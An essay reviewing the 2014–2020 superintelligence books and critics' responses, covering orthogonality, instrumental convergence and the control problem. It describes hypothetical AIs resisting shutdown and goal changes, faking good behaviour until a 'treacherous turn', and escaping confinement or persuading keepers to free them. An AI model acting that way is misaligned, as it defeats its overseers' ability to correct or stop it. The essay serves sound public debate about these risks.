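# Reviews and rebuttals of the superintelligence books of 2014–2020

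## What the books argued

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. People have worried about building one and failing to control it for nearly as long as computers have existed. Alan Turing told BBC listeners in 1951 that at some stage they should "expect the machines to take control", a remark that the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. For six decades, the people who worried about this were mostly specialists. Between 2014 and 2020, popular books introduced the concern to general readers, and reviews ranged from warm endorsement to flat disbelief.

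In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the American author James Barrat drew on interviews with AI researchers to warn that a machine of roughly human ability could improve itself beyond anyone's power to predict or restrain. Bostrom (2014) set the terms of the debate the following summer with *Superintelligence*. He argued that machines could pass quickly from human-level ability to superintelligence, and that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome unless their makers first learned how to control them. In *Life 3.0* (August 2017), the physicist Max Tegmark surveyed possible futures and attributed the danger to competence rather than malice. Russell, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, argued in *Human Compatible* (October 2019) that his own field had a mistaken idea of success, because it built machines to pursue fixed objectives that nobody can write down completely. In *The Precipice*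 (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord placed AI among the existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He argued that the stakes are large enough to make reducing these risks a task for the present generation. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the closest of these books to reportage, described machine-learning systems already in use and the researchers trying to make such systems do what people want.

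### The shared argument

The authors differ in emphasis, but most of what they have in common fits into five lines.

1. Machines can surpass human intelligence.
2. They may do so quickly.
3. High intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
4. Most goals make power and self-preservation useful.
5. So a machine with slightly wrong goals could be disastrous.

The last line follows only if we also assume that designers are liable to get a powerful machine's goals at least slightly wrong and that nobody will be able to correct the error afterwards. Bostrom spends much of the second half of his book on these two assumptions. His conclusion is more guarded than its reputation, and it is not a forecast. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map keyed to the book's chapters, centres on the thesis that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of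 an explosion in machine intelligence, and that such an explosion is "a serious possibility".

### Past the human level

Bostrom supported the first premise with a comparison to the great apes. Fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation set early humans apart from their ape ancestors, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argued that the fate of people would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. Besides artificial intelligence, he considered biological enhancement and whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular brain into software. The premise therefore did not depend on any one technology succeeding.

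Bostrom did not tie his argument to a particular date. He reported surveys that asked experts when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, and he thought they left too little probability for later dates.

The second premise rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that outdid every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people could, and its successor could do the same. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Writers now use the term "recursive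 self-improvement" for a system improving its own ability to improve itself.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, because reaching human level looked harder. The experts in the later surveys were more cautious. The combined sample gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom leaned towards a faster transition and offered a simple formula for the rate of growth. He put little weight on charts of accelerating economic growth, but he reported the economist Robin Hanson's figures, which imply that another jump as large as those that brought farming and industry would make the world economy double about every two weeks.

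The speed at which an AI improves affects who could resist it. The first superintelligence might gain what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described as a decisive advantage, enough to shape the future to its own preferences. Slower progress among many rivals would leave more time to notice and correct a mistake.

### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. The name refers to Bostrom's picture of intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at almost every point on the graph. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to promote human welfare, calculate the decimals of pi, or count the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom suspected that a machine with a goal as simple as the last two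 would be easier to build than one with human values.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on what he meant by intelligence, which was skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He did not include wisdom, or rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers give the word. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. This man will choose agony on Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit held that the preference is irrational. Bostrom took no side on that and replied only that the man might still plan superbly. He argued similarly that even if there are objective moral truths and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine could be excellent at planning and lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

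Bostrom admitted exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold very complicated motives, and a clever mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis concerns only what is logically possible, not how likely a bad goal is.

The fourth premise, instrumental convergence, is the claim that very different final goals make the same means useful. This would make some of the behaviour of superintelligent machines predictable even if their goals varied widely. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued along these lines in 2008, and Bostrom developed the idea into a list of five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

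The argument for survival is that a system with any long-term goal can usually do more for that goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stay switched on even if it doesn't value its own existence. Similarly, it would do less for its current goal if that goal were replaced, so it has a reason to stop people from changing it. Resources are useful because matter and energy can serve almost any purpose.

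Bostrom's claim was about many agents and a wide range of situations, and he qualified it further. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of partners. It might pass up extra intelligence if the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks. The argument for unlimited acquisition is strongest for a system without rivals. He wrote that nobody yet fully understands the strategic complications among competitors of similar power.

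His best-known example combines the two theses. In the 2003 version, a well-meaning team mistakenly builds a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no ill will toward people, but they are made of usable matter and might interfere with production, so it resists every attempt to change its goal and turns first the Earth, then growing stretches of space, into paperclip factories. A modest target might not prevent this. In a footnote, Bostrom considered a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that all 32 met the specification, if no other action served its goal better.

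### The control problem

The control problem is how to make a machine do what its makers want when it is more capable than they are. Bostrom divided the possible methods into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, for instance by confining it to an isolated computer, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He thought confinement was unreliable because a superintelligence might find a way out that its keepers had overlooked or, as he had already suggested in 2003, persuade one of them to release it.

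Good behaviour is poor evidence of good goals. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more decimals. Bostrom argued that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to do better without them. He later called this the treacherous turn.

In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) divides the task of making AI friendly into getting a machine to learn human goals, adopt them and retain them. He sees a particular difficulty with adoption, because an early system is too weak to resist correction but not intelligent enough to understand what people want, while a later one may understand perfectly but no longer let people change its goals. Parents have years in which a child can follow their reasons and is still open to persuasion. Tegmark thinks the equivalent period for a fast-improving machine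 might last days or hours.

### Where the authors part company

Bostrom's argument is largely about what is possible. If his two theses hold, we cannot assume that a superintelligence will be benign. Estimating how likely it is to be harmful requires further judgements about how quickly AI will advance and how well its designers will do, and these are much harder to defend from first principles.

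Tegmark accepted most of this framework but was less sure that a machine's goals would stay fixed. In 2003 Bostrom had argued that a machine with a friendly top goal would keep it, since giving it up would defeat the goal, and he called this point elementary. Tegmark pointed out that people outgrow their childhood aims and use contraception although they evolved to reproduce. He imagined a machine that has the goal of getting as many souls as possible into heaven and then discovers that souls don't exist. He was also more willing than Bostrom to dwell on good outcomes, though he told IEEE Spectrum that he had misgivings about every scenario in the book, however positive he tried to make it sound.

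Russell starts from engineering practice. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. He argues that this works in simulated chess, but that in the real world people are very unlikely to specify everything they care about, and a capable machine will pursue the incomplete objective anyway. His example from current technology is the software that selects what social-media users see. Its objective is clicks, and Russell argues that it learns to make users' clicking more predictable, though its makers might have hoped it would learn what users like.

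As a remedy, Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They should begin uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine estimates its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or minus 10 to its owner. Acting without asking is worth 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. Letting the owner decide is worth 5 on average, provided the owner knows whether the plan is good and will stop a bad one. A machine already certain that the plan is worth 10 gains nothing by waiting. Russell's argument does not require an intelligence explosion, only that machines grow more capable while the objectives people give them remain incomplete.

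Ord argues mainly from the stakes. He reasons that an existential catastrophe would destroy the lives or prospects of everyone alive, along with the whole future that might have followed, so even a modest probability justifies serious effort. He can therefore leave open many questions that Bostrom tries to settle. Christian's argument barely depends on superintelligence. He starts from existing systems, such as software that scores criminal defendants for risk and game-playing programs that run up points without doing what their programmers intended, and bases his larger worry on those cases. A reader who rejects the first two premises outright could still accept most of his book.

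### Where the objections fall

Critics have attacked different parts of the argument, and several of them leave the premises alone.

- Science fiction: no single premise, but the evidence for all of them, and above all for the first two.
- Anthropomorphism: premise 4, that most goals make power and self-preservation useful.
- The foolish goal: premise 3, that high intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
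- The missing consciousness: premises 1 and 4, on the ground that a machine without a mind has no intelligence or goals of its own.
- Intelligence as a single quantity: premise 1, that machines can surpass human intelligence, and premise 2, that they may do so quickly.
- Too far off: the date at which premise 1 might come true, and with it the urgency of the conclusion.
- Pascal's mugging: the step from the conclusion to action, where a vast stake outweighs a tiny probability.
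- Distraction from present harms: the priority of the conclusion over damage that AI systems already do.
- The outside view: the people who believe the argument, and the record of similar beliefs.

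## How newspapers, magazines and journals judged the books

Most of the prominent reviews were favourable. Reviewers usually agreed that the subject deserved serious thought, but complained about speculation, difficult prose or misplaced emphasis. Fewer named a premise they rejected. This section draws on well-known reviews, mainly of *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, rather than a representative sample, so it cannot show how common each opinion was.

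### *Superintelligence*

The Economist's reviewer, in "Clever cogs" (August 2014), noted that Bostrom had to spend much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture". The reviewer still found the book valuable, because adding a second intelligent species to the Earth would matter so much that the prospect deserved hard thought even if it seemed remote. Caspar Henderson, in the Guardian that July, was more doubtful about the technology. He wrote that even the most sophisticated machines so far were intelligent "in only a limited sense", and that people who expected AI to overtake human intelligence soon had already been disappointed once, in the 1960s. He still advised against dismissing the possibility.

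Both reviewers conceded that people cannot safely ignore superintelligence for the time being, which was the minimum Bostrom wanted. In his preface he called the opposite view a "null hypothesis". He expected his own book to contain serious errors but thought the null hypothesis was worse, and a reader can reject that hypothesis while doubting much of the rest of the book.

Several reviewers found Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* hard to read. The Philosophers' Magazine's joking round-up of reviews, *Superintelligence by Nick Bostrom*, quotes Tom Chivers in the Telegraph ("a damn hard read") and Clive Cookson in the Financial Times ("opaque"). Cookson was still convinced that the risk was large enough to start thinking about how to give future machines positive values. A July 2014 review on a popular-science blog gave the book three stars. The reviewer thought the first few chapters were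 for everyone and the rest read like a textbook for students of philosophy or AI, but recommended the book to anyone interested in either subject.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the magazine Axess (2014), thought Bostrom's clear thinking kept even the abstract passages readable. He suggested that the book might turn out to be the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, "or ever". He particularly admired Bostrom's caution in qualifying nearly every prediction and recommendation. Häggström would not say whether 2030 or 2200 was the more realistic date for a breakthrough. He raised no objection to Bostrom's two theses about goals, but said in a footnote that Robin Hanson's doubts about a very fast transition deserved serious attention.

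By late 2015 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a best-seller and the New Yorker had published a long profile of him. In that profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) called the book "often lucidly argued" but "punctuated by moments of messianic urgency", and found some passages too speculative to take seriously. He thought Bostrom was not aiming at deep originality, and that his contribution was to bring the discipline of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life. Many of these ideas had circulated among transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. Khatchadourian also suspected that Bostrom was arguing for a position while presenting himself as someone mapping the subject, and was perhaps afraid to be open about it.

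The profile covered the sceptics at length. Khatchadourian observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early". Jaron Lanier, a technology commentator at Microsoft, thought the whole subject was really religion.

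Khatchadourian countered them with some recent surprises. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said that getting a machine to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words, without understanding the images. His failed forecast is a reason to be wary of experts who are confident that superintelligence is far away, though it is not evidence that superintelligence is near.

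The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage assessed the book in more detail in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), published in the journal Futures. He was then at Arizona State University and later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had demolished the null hypothesis. He did not think Bostrom had settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and he cited doubts from Hanson, the researcher Katja Grace and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. He most valued the chapters on why obvious safety measures fail, which he thought would help people who design much weaker systems even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

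Brundage was less impressed by the chapters on policy. Bostrom proposes that society should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Brundage found this principle hard to disagree with but also hard to apply, because Bostrom says little about which technologies to slow or how to do it. Even on whole brain emulation, which he examines at some length, Bostrom reaches no firm conclusion. Bostrom also wants rival AI projects to collaborate, but he does not explain what would persuade competing companies to invest in one another. These criticisms concern what to do if the five premises are accepted, and do not dispute the premises themselves.

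Reviews continued to appear for nearly two years after publication. Thorn (2015) reviewed the book for the journal Minds and Machines, and Joshi (2016) reviewed it for RUSI, a defence think tank in London. Three academics criticised the book's argument. The philosopher John Searle raised the objection about consciousness, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised the one about foolish goals, and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence raised the one about intelligence as a single quantity.

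### Did the press misdescribe Bostrom?

Brundage complained that the media were full of mistaken accounts of Bostrom and his admirers. Many opinion pieces claimed to debunk them by listing what current AI could not do. Those lists did not address Bostrom's argument. He had already acknowledged that highly intelligent machines might be decades or more away, but argued that making them safe looked difficult enough to justify starting research now.

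Brundage cited two such articles. One, published in Business Insider in January 2015, had a headline on why Elon Musk was wrong to believe that "Intelligent Robots Will One Day Kill Us All". Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. The headline presented this possibility as a prediction and replaced AI with robots, which supports Brundage's complaint. The other article, in Gigaom, had a milder title, on why Musk was "right and wrong about AI".

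Khatchadourian, writing in a more careful publication, also misread Bostrom. As an example of extravagant speculation, he quotes a line in which Bostrom asks what would follow if we could establish that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom answers in the book that we would have no idea what the machine could do, since it might be superb at intelligence tests and not much else. He was cautioning against this kind of speculation, which reads too much into a number.

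Some of the dismissals were fair disagreements, however. Feigenbaum told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". That does answer Bostrom, since research on controlling AI could wait if it were true, but Feigenbaum gave no evidence for it. Etzioni accepted that the field would one day have to face these questions and said that much of the disagreement was about time scale, although his talk of Frankenstein sounds like caricature.

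Sympathetic readers could overstate Bostrom's position too. Brundage summarised him as arguing that the default outcome of developing superintelligence "is likely to be catastrophic". Bostrom himself wrote only that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

### *Life 3.0*

The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed Tegmark's book for the Guardian in September 2017, and Gulf News also ran the review, as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He praised Tegmark for explaining the basic terms clearly and for turning attention away from evil robots. His main complaint was that Tegmark neglected biotechnology. Harari expected AI to transform society long before superintelligence, because even "crude and dumb" systems would be able to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires, which he suggested might result in "apocalypse by shopping".

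Harari thought Tegmark was probably right to consider the future on a cosmic scale, but feared that most readers would not do so. He doubted that political systems that can barely plan for decades would plan for millennia. This doubt concerns whether anyone will act on Tegmark's argument and leaves open whether the argument is sound.

The physicist Brian Keating was also largely persuaded. In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* (Physics Today), Keating (2018) agreed with Tegmark that people should prepare for superintelligent AI in advance, because they could not safely learn from their mistakes in the usual way. He disliked the book's admiring treatment of Musk and its frequent appeals for funding for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. He also objected that Tegmark's definition of life would count a thermostat as alive and leave it unclear whether a bacterium is. By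 Keating's own summary, though, the definition requires a living thing to preserve the complexity of its information when it replicates, so it seems to correctly include bacteria, which copy themselves, and exclude thermostats, which do not.

In *Prometheus Wired*, a hostile review in New Left Review, Impett complained that *Life 3.0* contains more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and still less about their role in global capitalism. He likened Tegmark's case for concern to Pascal's wager. He also pointed out that the AI safety movement did not grow out of worries among engineers in machine-learning laboratories, and that physicists and wealthy industrialists were prominent in it.

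Impett's most precise objection is to Tegmark's claim that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". Turing showed that any computer with a certain minimum set of operations can simulate any other, given unlimited time and memory. Tegmark infers that computation does not depend on the material that carries it out, and goes on to make his claim about intelligence. Impett replied that this claim does not follow, because Turing's result concerns what a machine can compute, not whether it could learn about the world by reading Wikipedia and Twitter without ever touching anything. Impett was right about the logic, but language models have since learned a great deal about the world from text, which weakens the practical doubt behind his objection.

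### *Human Compatible*

General reviewers received Russell's book more favourably. Ian Sample in the Guardian called it the most important book on AI that year, and Richard Waters in the Financial Times praised its "bracing intellectual rigour". Gilbey (2019), reviewing it in Times Higher Education, was impressed by its bold attempt to assess where AI was heading. Vernon, reviewing it for the Church Times in *AI and forgetting being human*, recommended it to both specialists and general readers and approved of its lack of hype. James McConnachie in the Times thought the book "fascinating and significant", but found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy.

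In *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander called Russell's *Human Compatible* a "bizarrely normal, respectable book", even though it keeps the strange ideas. Russell even quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on a cyberspace full of superminds whose affairs are as far above ours as ours are above those of bacteria. Alexander thought Russell could report aliens landing on the White House lawn in a way that readers would find interesting before they turned to the sports page. If he was right, some of the resistance to earlier books may have been a reaction to their tone.

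Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI at Cambridge, thought the book was often funny and one of the clearest introductions to the field. But in her review, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020), also in Physics Today, she argued that too many people were writing about superintelligence when issues such as algorithmic injustice were more pressing. She agreed that a few brilliant people should work on superintelligence, but stressed "a few".

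Dihal also found Russell's definition of intelligence confusing, but the sentence she quotes is his definition of *beneficial* machines, as those whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. He defines intelligent machines separately, as those whose actions can be expected to achieve their own objectives. His warning depends on this difference, because a machine can be intelligent without being beneficial.

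David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote the harshest review. His piece on Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, "Raging robots, hapless humans", appeared in *Nature* in October 2019. He objected, among other things, that Russell had not convinced him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. *The Economist*'s reviewer had used the same phrase in 2014, when reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but thought the subject deserved hard thinking even if the prospect was remote.

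Russell argues that nobody knows how long it will take to build superintelligent machines or to make them safe, so safety research should start early. To refute this, a critic would have to show that superintelligence is impossible, or so unlikely that preparing for it is a waste of effort. Leslie's objection, as it stands, shows neither. But Russell does have to show that superintelligence is more than barely possible. He relies heavily on the economic pressure to keep improving AI, and a sceptic can fairly answer that money does not guarantee that a scientific problem will be solved.

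Leslie also objected to one of Russell's thought experiments, in which people ask a machine to reduce the acidity of the oceans and it succeeds by a process that uses up so much oxygen that they suffocate. Leslie wrote that he "struggles to identify any intelligence" in this. By Russell's definition the machine is highly intelligent, since it achieved its objective by carrying out chemistry on a planetary scale. Leslie seems to think intelligence includes some judgement about what is worth doing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a similar view in the New York Times later that month.

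Even if we adopted Leslie's meaning of "intelligent" and didn't apply it to the machine, the people in the example would still be dead. The objection succeeds only if a machine could not become that good at chemistry and planning without also acquiring the judgement to stop. Russell agrees that a well-designed machine would ask before using up the oxygen, and he proposes keeping machines uncertain about human preferences so that they will ask. He and Leslie disagree about whether greater intelligence would produce that caution by itself.

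| Book | Outlet | Reviewer | Verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | The Economist, 2014 | Unsigned | Valuable | Much of it is speculation |
| *Superintelligence* | Guardian, 2014 | Henderson | Worth taking seriously | Current machines have only limited intelligence |
| *Superintelligence* | Axess, 2014 | Häggström | Perhaps the most important warning since *Silent Spring* | A very fast transition is open to doubt |
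| *Superintelligence* | Futures, 2015 | Brundage | The best work on the subject so far | Few concrete proposals for policy |
| *Superintelligence* | New Yorker, 2015 | Khatchadourian | Often lucid | Messianic and speculative passages |
| *Life 3.0* | Guardian, 2017 | Harari | Clear and useful | Neglects biotechnology |
| *Life 3.0* | Physics Today, 2018 | Keating | Persuasive | Too much about Musk and Tegmark's institute |
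| *Life 3.0* | New Left Review | Impett | Hostile | Little on how machine learning works |
| *Human Compatible* | Nature, 2019 | Leslie | Hostile | Superintelligence may never arrive |
| *Human Compatible* | The Times, 2019 | McConnachie | Fascinating | Uneven difficulty |
| *Human Compatible* | Physics Today, 2020 | Dihal | Clear and funny | Superintelligence gets too much attention |

### Generalists, specialists and the passing of time

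In this selection, newspaper reviewers were kinder than academics. No newspaper reviewer rejected a book outright, but the academics were divided. Häggström, Brundage and Keating were favourable, and Searle, Davis, Lawrence and Leslie were not. This may be partly because the two groups asked different questions. The hostile academics usually examined a particular premise, while newspaper reviewers mostly asked whether the subject deserved attention. A book can pass that test even if one of its premises is false, so favourable newspaper reviews are weak evidence that its argument is sound.

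AI researchers did not all agree either. Russell publicly supported Bostrom well before publishing his own book, *Human Compatible*. Bengio, whose doubts Brundage had quoted in 2015, called Russell's book "essential reading" in the praise at the front of Penguin's edition. Publishers choose such praise to sell books, so it does not show how many experts disagreed. It also does not prove that Bengio had changed his mind, because the doubt he had raised in 2015, that growing complexity might stop machines from becoming superintelligent, is compatible with Russell's argument.

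The idea seems to have become more respectable. Khatchadourian describes a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, in California, where most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review of *Life 3.0* for the Wall Street Journal, Rose (2017) thought the idea had more credence than a few years earlier, partly thanks to Tegmark.

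The reviews alone cannot confirm that acceptance was growing, because the later ones concern different books. Russell was an eminent AI researcher with a dry sense of humour, while Bostrom was a philosopher whose prose had tired some reviewers. Readers' response in 2019 may therefore have owed more to the author than to any change in opinion. Impett's and Leslie's attacks also came after Rose had noticed the trend.

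The complaints shifted somewhat. Reviewers in 2014 worried mostly about speculation, while Harari and Dihal later wanted more attention to AI that already existed or would arrive sooner. Brundage had already raised this concern in 2015, pointing out that AI affected billions of people every day and that governing it more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence ever arrived.

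## The charge of science fiction

People who call the superintelligence books science fiction may mean that the idea came from novels and films, that only a vivid story supports it, or that a detailed story about the future is less probable than it feels. Defenders need to answer each charge separately.

### Where the idea came from

In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped motivate the revival of the idea in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He thought Bostrom's picture of the future drew on HAL 9000, the murderous spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL is good at everything, has no rivals, and has a fixed goal unknown to its crew. Wilks also detected in the book "a boyhood attraction to monsters and scifi", and mentioned its pictures of monsters with girls in flimsy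 dresses.

By Wilks's own account, Bostrom printed those pictures soon after telling readers that a superintelligence would not have the human goal of carrying off girls, so they make more sense as examples of a mistake than as signs of enthusiasm. The likeness to HAL does not prove influence either. Wilks began his lecture with Turing's warning of 1951 and Good's paper of 1965, both of which predate the 1968 film.

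Stories about dangerous machines are much older than Turing. The history in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a joint report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, starts with Homer. It includes Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots destroying their masters. The report also mentions unpublished research on the literary influences on Turing's 1950 paper about machine intelligence. Technology also influenced fiction. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) points out that the Greeks who told stories about bronze automata lived among very skilled mechanics and metalworkers.

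Even if Wilks was right about Bostrom's motives, that would not make Bostrom's argument wrong. Judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it is the genetic fallacy. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, which turned out to work.

The origin of a belief matters when the believer has no other reason for it. Films would have made the idea of a machine uprising familiar whether or not it was a real danger, so its familiarity is not evidence of danger. A person whose worry comes entirely from films should therefore discount it, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a reader who was persuaded by Bostrom's arguments about goals.

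Wilks advised readers of alarming articles to ask whether the author knew the technology or had worked with it, because otherwise the author might be no better a prophet than Wells or Jules Verne. He accepted that philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus had done AI good by questioning its methods, but thought Bostrom had declared the field dangerous without examining those methods. This is a good reason to check Bostrom's technical claims, but it does not apply to Russell, an AI researcher who published a similar warning five months after the lecture.

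### What is left without the story

Wilks also called *Superintelligence* "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis. He singled out Bostrom's suggestion that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would be at least weakly superintelligent if it were extended to contain something like the Library of Congress. Wilks replied that Watson did not understand the texts it searched, and had won largely because it could press the button faster than people. Impett similarly complained that Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, ignored the practical difficulty of building a superintelligence, yet gave a whole chapter to space colonisation, with black-hole power plants and voyages to Alpha Centauri by laser sail. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked for better science fiction, and compared AI risk to string theory because nobody could test it by experiment.

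One way to judge this charge is to remove the stories and see which premises lose their support. Removing Tegmark's chapter on space would not affect any of the five premises the books share. Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence does not depend on the paperclip factory.

Wilks seems to have missed this argument. He said Bostrom never explained why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed or why its values would be hostile to people. Bostrom had explained the first with his list of instrumental goals, and his hypothetical paperclip machine did harm without hostility. Wilks could have argued that these explanations fail, and Tegmark himself doubted that goals would stay fixed. But a reader can assess Bostrom's arguments without picturing any particular future.

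Wilks speculated that because people have usually worshipped the creator they believed in, a superintelligence might feel similarly about humanity, even if it realised that it was cleverer than its makers. He thought this at least as plausible as Bostrom's assumption, but he gave no reason to expect a machine to share the feelings behind human religion.

The charge has more force against the premises that machines can surpass human intelligence and may do so quickly. Bostrom supported these with a comparison to apes, Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, and surveys of expert opinion, but not with experiments on machines like the ones he feared. Many specialists remained unconvinced. Almost all the participants interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought superintelligence better suited to fiction than to reality.

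Some of the argument has since become easier to test. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that people can now put an AI model in a situation where it could misbehave and see whether it does. He says it often does. Such tests can provide evidence about the goals of existing systems, but they cannot show how a superintelligence would behave.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a better case for the sceptics in 2016 by comparing Bostrom's predictions with Jules Verne's. In *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), Verne foresaw that people would travel to the Moon and that Americans would get there first. But he had his travellers shot there from an enormous gun, and the astronauts who went 104 years later used a rocket. Lawrence thought Bostrom's predictions would prove similarly imprecise, and that this weakened the case for doing much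 work on regulation in advance.

How much the charge of science fiction weakens the case for preparing early depends on the kind of preparation. In 1865, a committee on the safety of giant guns for shooting people to the Moon would have wasted its time, but one that studied how travellers could breathe on the way and get home would have done useful work, whatever vehicle they eventually used. Bostrom's claims about goals resemble the second committee's work, because he meant them to apply to any sufficiently capable agent. Detailed plans for controlling a particular design are closer to the first committee's work.

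Wilks's more fundamental objection was that Bostrom put inference and goals at the centre of AI when the field had largely turned to machine learning from large amounts of data. If future systems have nothing like goals, even Bostrom's general claims will not apply to them. The objection looked stronger in 2019 than it does now. Developers still train systems on large amounts of data, but they then use reinforcement learning to reward success at tasks, which makes it more natural to describe the resulting systems as pursuing goals.

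### Why detail can mislead

Lawrence compared Bostrom's technical detail to Ian Fleming's. In *Dr No*, the armourer recommends a Berns Martin holster for James Bond's new Walther PPK, and readers who know nothing about guns are likely to find the conversation convincing. But the holster is for a revolver and the PPK is an automatic. Lawrence thought many of Bostrom's ideas were similarly fragile once an expert examined them.

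Wilks had the same suspicion about Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence, which divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. A formula can make a guess look like a measurement when nobody knows what numbers to put into it. Wilks called this one "decorative rather than quantitative mathematics" and noticed that it looked like Ohm's law, in which current is voltage divided by resistance.

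Adding detail can make a prediction less probable but never more so, regardless of the forecaster's expertise. "Americans will reach the Moon" is at least as probable as "Americans will reach the Moon in a shell fired from a gun", because the second is true only if the first is. Yet added details often make a story feel more believable. Judging the detailed version more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

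The effect is large even when every part of a story is likely. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each step has a 50% chance, the result is about 3%. A reader can therefore find every step in an argument more likely than not and still consistently reject the conclusion.

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used this method in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He identified five ways in which people might escape disaster and estimated the chance of each, on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

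| Way of escape | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better safety methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| People notice a near miss and shut the machines down | 60% | 40% |
| The machines are unable to overpower humanity | 20% | 80% |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives about 2.6%. The blogger thought this meant a reader was much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

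Harms answered by citing what Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's first complaint is that people don't revise their estimates enough as they imagine each step coming true. Suppose each of the five steps looks 50% likely at the start, but if the first came true, each of the others would become 80% likely. The chance of all five is then about 20%, but someone who forgets to revise would put it at 3%.

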